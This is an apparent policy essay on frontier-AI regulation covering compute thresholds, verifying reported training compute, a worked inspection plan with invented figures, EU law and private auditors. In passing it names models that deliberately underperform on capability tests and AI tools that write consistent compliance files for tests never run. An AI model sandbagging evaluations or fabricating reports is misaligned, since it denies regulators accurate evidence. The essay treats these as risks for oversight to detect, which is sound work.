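The EU would presume that both companies' models have systemic risk. Its lower threshold gives it some protection against efficiency gains, but how long that protection lasts depends on the pace of those gains. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, abilities that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the Biden administration first used that figure, would need about 2 × 10^25 now. Nesov guesses that methods that became available during 2026 alone cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If that happened every year, abilities that need 10^26 operations today would drop below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

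### Efficiency is not avoidance

A developer that trains a better model with less computation has done nothing wrong, and Kaplan's disclosure is evidence only of efficiency. There is no documented case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to escape regulation. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have done so. In October, the investor David Sacks complained about a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, which he said Anthropic had written (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A company trying to stay under 10^26 would have little reason to ask for a threshold ten times lower.

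A developer close to a threshold could still avoid it easily. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 removes about 6% of the training, and the model would probably be only slightly worse. A developer could also move work into steps that the law doesn't clearly count, such as generating synthetic data. Given Spain's experience with its revenue threshold, at least some developers would very likely try to avoid these thresholds.

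As in Rowan's case, the developer's earlier plans can help a regulator tell the two apart. An engineer's note that further training had stopped improving the model points to efficiency, while a run that ends at 99% of the threshold with every measure still improving needs an explanation. The motive matters if the regulator suspects the developer of reporting a false count or wants to predict its next move. It doesn't make the model more or less dangerous, so an inspector worried about weapons or cyberattacks should care about Willow either way.

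### What compute lines are good for

A developer can work out how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens to book the chips. It therefore knows months ahead whether a law will apply, and the regulator can prepare. Tests of a model's abilities can't provide this early notice, because the model doesn't exist yet.

The count is also easy to make, since it takes only two numbers, and it excludes nearly every company that uses AI without an official having to look at any of them. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The invented model's main run would then cost about $12.5 million. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, and a company that can pay that much can also afford the paperwork.

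California law requires the Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but Nesov's guesses suggest that outsiders would struggle to verify it without the developer's records.

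Critics also object to the number. The Center for Data Innovation argues that 10^26 has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed that threshold when the Biden administration chose it, and Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The center cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as they did Anthropic's, those totals are too high. Either way, the threshold could cover many ordinary models and miss a few of the best ones.

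Part of this dispute is about the threshold's purpose. A regulator that wants to watch the newest abilities, which nobody yet understands, should raise the threshold as the leading developers advance, which keeps the list short. The Center for Data Innovation wants something like this. But if the aim is to watch any model that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient, since the weapon is just as dangerous when the model is two years behind the leaders. If a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^25 operations today and efficiency triples every year, the cost of training a model with that ability falls from about $70 million to under $8 million in two years at the same chip prices. Many more companies could then afford to train one.

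SB 53's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Sacks objects that the 10^25 draft would eventually cover startups. He may be right, but if the startups' models have the dangerous abilities, the better objection is to what the law would require of them. A regulator can cover 200 companies if most of them only have to submit a short form.

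### Why revenue makes a poor second test

A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of the strictest duties. It is also easy to check, because companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors. But a laboratory can raise $3 billion, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing. California law would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would publish short reports and wouldn't need a full safety framework.

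The revenue test also uses the previous year's figure, so a developer whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026 becomes "large" only in January 2027. Like computation, revenue doesn't measure what a developer's models can do.

### Tests, budgets and designation

The most direct alternative is to define frontier models by their abilities. The EU already does so in principle. Its law defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models', and the amount of computation used in training only creates a presumption that a model has them. But a regulator would have to test every plausible candidate just to decide which ones to test thoroughly, and a developer might deliberately make its model do badly on the tests. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),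 the evaluation group METR found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between computation and ability. It shows how well a model predicts text after its main training run, so it falls when developers use more computation or a better method. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their own progress. A threshold based on loss would have caught Willow. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

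Legislators could instead look at the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. A measure proposed for the California ballot, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows what the criteria might be. Its signs of scale include:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
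- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training with more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees working on AI

The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) explains that a company would also have to control AI systems above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would set. A threshold based on research spending would cover the laboratory with no revenue, and Willow too if it spends as much as its rivals. But a company has some freedom in what it books as research, and a small team that distils a dangerous model cheaply would fall below all six figures.

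Designation can reach a developer whose model falls below the compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can place such a model in the stricter tier after considering its size, training data, test results and how many people and businesses use it. This is slow, because officials must build a case for each model and the developer can contest it. The Commission also has to know the model exists, and it lacks the staff to prepare more than a few decisions a year. Designation works best as a supplement to the threshold, for a few unusual models.

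California may come to rely less on its threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. If legislators adopt them, they will still need a way to decide which companies get the most attention. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's system for years.

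### Checking a developer that reports being below the line

A regulator can begin by requiring developers to register planned training runs above a level set well below the compute threshold, say at a quarter of it. Developers would report the number of parameters and tokens, the chips they will use and where those chips are. The regulator would then have a list of companies to ask about and written plans to compare with the actual runs. A company that later reports a smaller run than it registered can explain the change. Failing to register when required would be a violation that is easy to prove.

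A senior manager would then sign the final count, and a false count would carry a penalty. If a false count saves a developer $5 million and the regulator has a 12% chance of exposing it, the fine must exceed about $42 million to deter this, far more than New York's cap allows.

Cloud companies' records are the best independent evidence, for the same reason that employers' wage reports are in tax. They contain chip-hours, which a regulator can turn into operations:

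operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of the peak achieved

The hypothetical model's main run would take 4,000 chips about 65 days, or 6.25 million chip-hours, if each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and averaged 40% of it. The cloud company would know how many chip-hours it billed, but it may not know that percentage. At 30%, the same chip-hours would amount to 6.8 × 10^24 operations, and at 50% they would amount to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. The regulator can still use the billing records to spot odd claims. If the developer reported only 4 × 10^24 operations, its expensive chips would have been running at 18% of their peak speed, and the regulator should ask why.

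A small enough bill can show that a developer stayed below the threshold. Even at full speed, these chips would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 operations, so a developer that used fewer can't have reached the threshold on them. The regulator also has to know how precise the chips' arithmetic was, because the laws count every operation the same. Nesov notes that chips usually do twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many.

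No law in the table makes cloud companies report on AI training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Even if cloud companies had to report, a developer could split a training run among several of them, so someone would have to add up their records. A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud company to report on it, so the regulator would have to rely on chip sales and electricity bills. These give a ceiling on the developer's total computation but don't separate training from answering customers' questions.

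Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to separate them. Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose of every workload, and auditors would check the logs. They concede that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to learn how a company divides its computing, but it isn't accurate enough for a threshold if the 6% applies to the company's total. A developer that uses 2 × 10^27 operations a year could hide 1.2 × 10^26 within that margin, which is enough to train a frontier model by California's definition.

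Some developers may voluntarily admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company to monitor, among other things, how it allocates compute. A regulator could use their findings, but the companies most likely to understate their compute are the least likely to admit evaluators.

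The regulator would spot-check the remaining developers. An inspector with the model's files can count its parameters in minutes. Training tokens are harder to verify, because the developer could show a shortened log. The inspector could ask for copies of the model saved during training, pick two at random, and have the developer repeat a short stretch of the training between them to see whether the recorded data and chip-hours produce the same result. The check should also cover later training and any synthetic data, which a developer could leave out even if its log of the main run is accurate.

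## A worked inspection plan for thirty developers

Suppose a regulator has forty inspectors, close to the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit. It oversees thirty developers, five of which build frontier models. All the numbers in its plan are invented. Each inspector works 44 weeks a year and spends 60% of that time on inspections and the rest on training, management and legal work. That gives 40 × 44 × 0.6, or about 1,050 staff-weeks of inspection a year.

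| Work | Staff-weeks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent teams at the five frontier developers | 5 × 100 = 500 | An examiner who only visits a very large bank spends most of the visit learning how it works. |
| File reviews of the other 25 | 25 × 4 = 100 | Danish taxpayers hid almost no income that someone else had reported, so reviewers compare each file with outside records. |
| Deep inspections chosen by score and judgement | 5 × 40 = 200 | In Gujarat, visits that officials chose cut pollution about three times as much as random ones would have. |
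| Deep inspections drawn by lot from the remaining 20 | 2 × 40 = 80 | A tax authority that audits only the firms it suspects can't discover that it suspects the wrong ones. |
| Checks of companies that report being below a threshold | 10 × 5 = 50 | Spanish companies crowded just below the revenue line where closer supervision began. |
| Reserve for incidents | 120 | When some banks got into trouble, American supervisors made time for them by neglecting small banks. |

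A permanent team comes to about four people, and a deep inspection could take five people eight weeks. The ten companies near a threshold are not among the thirty developers because they say the law doesn't cover them.

File reviewers can start with what developers already submit. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list notifications of systemic-risk models, safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents. Companies that haven't signed the code of practice also submit an explanation of how they intend to comply. Each developer then gets a rough score based on its review, with points for what its models can do, how fast it is growing and how badly it answered questions. Officials pick the five developers with the highest scores, and give written reasons if they pick one with a lower score instead.

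*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on the plan's staff-weeks. It describes four levels of private audit and estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that the lowest costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. If an auditor's week costs $10,000 (also invented), the lowest level buys 30 to 60 weeks of work and the next at least 100. A deep inspection in the plan takes 40 staff-weeks, so it is about as large as a lowest-level audit. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it can't find deliberate concealment, or gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do. The regulator has compulsory powers that private auditors lack, but it can't examine a whole company closely in 40 staff-weeks. It would do better to pick two or three of the developer's claims and trace each one back to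 the logs.

### Which claims to test at the frontier developers

The regulator inspects all five frontier developers every year, so for them it only has to choose which models and claims to test. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare the options. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Checks of access controls and logs stay valid longer, and checks of how the company makes decisions stay valid longest and cost the least.

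Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a team that tested models once a year would miss about two releases in three. It could instead review the developer's decision-making once a year, test each major release, and use software to monitor the live system for changes. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend matching checks to the speed of change.

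Suppose one team has 60 staff-weeks for testing the developer's claims, and that exposing a false claim prevents the harm.

| Developer's claim | Chance it is false | Harm if false | Chance a test exposes it | Staff-weeks | Harm prevented per staff-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments have no internet access | 10% | €200 million | 80% | 5 | €3.2 million |
| The model gives no real help with making a pathogen | 1% | €20 billion | 50% | 40 | €2.5 million |
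| Filters block requests for help with cyberattacks | 30% | €100 million | 90% | 15 | €1.8 million |
| Managers follow the company's release rules | 20% | €50 million | 60% | 10 | €0.6 million |

The team should test the first three claims, which use up its 60 weeks. But the 1% figure for the pathogen claim is a guess. If the true figure is 0.1%, that test prevents only €0.25 million of harm per staff-week and drops to last place.

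A light preliminary test can help here. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with light tests and moving to demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Its example is a model that finds flaws in software. A test called HonestCyberEval points the model to the section of code that contains a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, though a model that passes may not manage one either. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions. CyberGym covers more flaws, of more varied kinds, but appears to cost the most. If a four-week preliminary test settled the pathogen question, the team would have 36 weeks for other claims.

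Testing works only if the model performs as well as it can. Brundage and colleagues introduce checks for deliberate underperformance at their second level of auditing, because these checks require access to the model's internals. A permanent team could do them. It should also test a version without safety filters, to see what would happen if the filters failed, and confirm that the model it tested is the one the public uses.

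### What the lottery deters

Each of the twenty developers in the lottery has a 10% chance of inspection. If inspectors find an existing violation 80% of the time, a violator has an 8% chance of getting caught. A violator that is caught loses its gain and pays the penalty. In the inspection game, the lottery therefore deters only violations whose gain is below about 9% of the penalty (8/92).

The lottery deters only violations with small gains. Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, a developer with a turnover of up to €500 million faces a fine of at most €15 million, so the lottery deters violations worth less than €1.3 million to the developer. With a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €5.2 million. Under New York's $1 million cap for a first violation, it is $87,000. Actual EU fines may also be well below the maximum, partly because the Commission has to take account of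 any commitments the developer made under the code of practice.

Suppose a developer would save €5 million by skipping its tests. This lottery would deter it only if it expected a fine of about €58 million. If it expects only €20 million, the regulator has to inspect five of the twenty each year, which takes 200 staff-weeks instead of 80.

Quick checks take less staff time than deep inspections, so the regulator could do them more often. Suppose a two-week check finds a violation one time in five. The regulator could check all twenty developers twice a year in the 80 staff-weeks the lottery takes. A violator would then have a 36% chance of being caught, which would deter violations that gain a developer up to 56% of the penalty. But a developer that has faked its results well enough to pass one quick check will probably pass the next one too, so the regulator still needs some deep inspections.

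The plan already includes one low-effort check, the file review. If it catches one violation in ten, the yearly chance of getting caught rises from 8% to 17%, and the limit rises from 9% to 21% of the penalty. If inspectors also ask for five years of records, a violation that leaves a lasting trace has a 34% chance of being found through the lottery alone.

The five inspections chosen by score don't add much deterrence against a developer that cheats carefully, because it will keep its file looking good and its score low.

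### When the year doesn't go to plan

Suppose an incident in March uses up the reserve, and another in September needs 80 more staff-weeks. The regulator should drop two of the five chosen inspections, even though those were probably the most likely to find something. Cancelling the lottery would also free exactly 80 staff-weeks, and outsiders might not notice for months, but once developers found out, they would stop believing in the 10% chance. If the September incident happened at a frontier developer, the permanent team there could do much of the work.

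Suppose a sixth developer reaches the frontier. Its team needs 100 weeks, and the regulator saves only four by no longer doing the developer's file review. Taking the other 96 weeks from the chosen inspections would reduce them from five to two. Splitting the existing time among six teams would give each of them 84 weeks, which is probably tolerable for a year while the regulator asks for four more inspectors. The regulator can't keep splitting the time as more developers reach the frontier, because with eight, each team would have only 64 weeks, or the work of two to three people.

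Faster file reviews would change the plan more. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI systems will do much of the work of complying with regulation, such as running safety tests, writing reports and corresponding with regulators. They also expect regulators to automate some of their own work. Suppose this automation cuts the staff time for file reviews tenfold (an invented figure), from 100 weeks to 10. The time saved would cover two more lottery inspections, with ten weeks left over. The chance of a lottery inspection would rise to 20%, and the lottery would deter violations whose gains are up to 19% of the penalty.

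But developers would use the same tools to write their files. An AI system could produce a complete and consistent file even if the tests it describes never took place. Suppose file reviews then catch 2% of violations instead of 10%. With the extra lottery inspections, a violator's overall chance of getting caught is about 18%, almost the same as before. If the government instead cuts the regulator's staff because file reviews have become cheaper, the chance falls to about 10%. The regulator should therefore spend the savings on deep inspections and ask for evidence that reviewers can check, such as raw logs and cloud bills.

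O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might inspect a developer less often or less invasively if it properly uses an approved compliance tool. A developer would lose this benefit if it gave the tool misleading information. But the regulator may need to inspect the developer to discover this, so developers that use these tools should stay in the lottery at the full rate.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that some rules should take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. For example, a rule might take effect only once a tool can tell whether a model is dangerous enough for the law to cover, at no more than $10,000 per model and with error rates of at most 1%. This would protect small developers from high costs. But if the tool checked 500 models and two were dangerous, a 1% error rate would also produce about five false alarms, so people would still have to examine about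 seven models. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that such a rule could come too late if dangerous models arrive before the tool does. Some compliance work, such as guarding a data centre, will also stay expensive.

### Whether the EU could use a lottery

In the EU, most of the lottery would need two steps, because the AI Office can't evaluate a model for compliance until an information request has proved insufficient. The Office would draw lots to choose which developers receive a request, then use their answers to choose which models to evaluate. Documents that developers must already keep are the safest to request, because Article 91, in the European Commission's text, applies its "necessary" test only to additional information.

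Having two steps weakens the lottery. If a violator's answers look insufficient only half the time, the chance of finding a violation at a developer it draws falls from 80% to 40%. The lottery then deters only violations that gain the developer less than about 4% of the penalty.

The Office can skip the request for information when it investigates the dangers of models with systemic risk, probably even without an alert from the scientific panel. Article 92 doesn't mention drawing lots, but it requires a request for access to give reasons, and the European Commission's 2026 regulation requires the access to suit the evaluation's objectives. A random draw explains why the Office picked one developer over another, but not why inspectors need the source code. The Office could solve this by first choosing a risk to investigate, such as help with cyberattacks, and then drawing lots among the models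 that might pose it.

The Office must also consult the AI Board before an evaluation. If it has to do so for each model, officials from the member states will know which developer is next before the developer does, and the name could leak.

Equal treatment, a general principle of EU law, requires authorities to treat similar cases alike unless they have an objective reason not to. A lottery that gives similar developers the same chance of inspection seems easy to defend, and differences in what developers' models can do are a good reason to inspect some more than others. Targeting the same half of the alphabet every year, as in Lando and Shavell's tax example, would be much harder to justify. The Office should also be ready to explain the lighter treatment of code signatories that Christoph describes. Any prediction about how a court would rule is a guess.

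The Office must also act proportionately. According to Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the Office but write in a personal capacity, this means that any evaluation developers have to carry out must serve its purpose and be the least burdensome of the equally effective options. Its burden also must not clearly outweigh its benefit, given the developer's size and capacity. The same principle applies to the Office's own inspections. A 40-week inspection might be excessive at a company with 30 employees but reasonable at one with 3,000.

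Inspectors could reduce the burden by starting with ten weeks of light checks and stopping if they find no problems. A violator that can pass the light checks would then escape the rest, so inspectors should sometimes continue anyway. A harder legal problem is that most of the lottery's benefit comes from the eighteen developers it doesn't pick. A court might not count that benefit when weighing the burden on the two selected developers.

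### Sharing the work with auditors

The regulator could leave some audits to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies did more of the auditing where possible harm was severe and uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, with private auditors handling security, governance and simpler model tests under public oversight. They estimate that a public body in the EU or the US might still need hundreds of staff for audits. The study describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well each arrangement works.

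Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors more of the work, including tests with deep access, and set up a body to audit the auditors, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for the expertise, staff and speed needed. Gomez and colleagues see a role for a developer's internal auditors, who report to the board and can examine sensitive systems with less risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to give credible assurance by themselves. A regulator could still ask for the internal auditors' reports and check which problems the company has left unfixed.

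Under Stein and colleagues' division of work, private auditors might take over 200 of the 500 staff-weeks at the frontier developers. If the regulator used 40 staff-weeks to recheck their work, it would have 160 left for four more deep inspections. This seems better than also giving auditors the most dangerous tests, at least while developers choose and pay their auditors.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model to show how paying auditors for each violation they find can fail. In the model, private regulators first decide whether to invest in good detection, and AI companies see that decision before choosing whether to be safe. In the main example, good detection costs a regulator 1 and the government pays 1.2.

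If the government pays only for violations found, companies behave safely whenever they see a good regulator. That regulator finds no violations, so it earns nothing and loses the 1 it invested. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even, so regulators stop investing and companies behave unsafely again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back from any that misses a violation. The good regulator then gains 0.2, while the one that didn't invest still gains nothing.

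The second scheme works less well if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. Even a good regulator then misses violations so often that it loses about 0.6 on average. The government also has to find out what the private regulators missed. In the plan, the 40 weeks of rechecking would do this, much as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

### Finding out whether the plan works

The lottery covers too few developers to measure how common violations are. Even if inspectors found none in five years, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 32%.

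Comparing the lottery with the chosen inspections is also slow. Suppose that after five years officials have found violations at 12 of the 25 developers they chose and 2 of the 10 drawn by lot. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight, so these results would be only weak evidence that the officials choose well.

The regulator can learn faster if officials write down the percentage chance of finding a violation, along with their reasons, before each inspection. If they did the same for file reviews and threshold checks, they would make 42 predictions a year. If officials find violations in only 30% of the cases they rated at 70%, they are too suspicious, and the regulator should rely less on their judgement when it picks the five deep inspections.

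The regulator should also test the assumption that inspectors find 80% of violations, which it could do by having two teams inspect the same developer separately. Suppose the first team finds eight violations, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so its detection rate is roughly 60%. The true rate is probably lower, because both teams may miss the violations that are hardest to find. A second team takes 40 staff-weeks, so the regulator could do this once a year by giving up one chosen inspection.

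These double inspections would also help the regulator interpret a fall in the number of violations it finds. Developers may be complying more or hiding violations better. If the second team keeps finding serious problems that the first one missed, the regulator should spend more time on each inspection, even if that means doing fewer.
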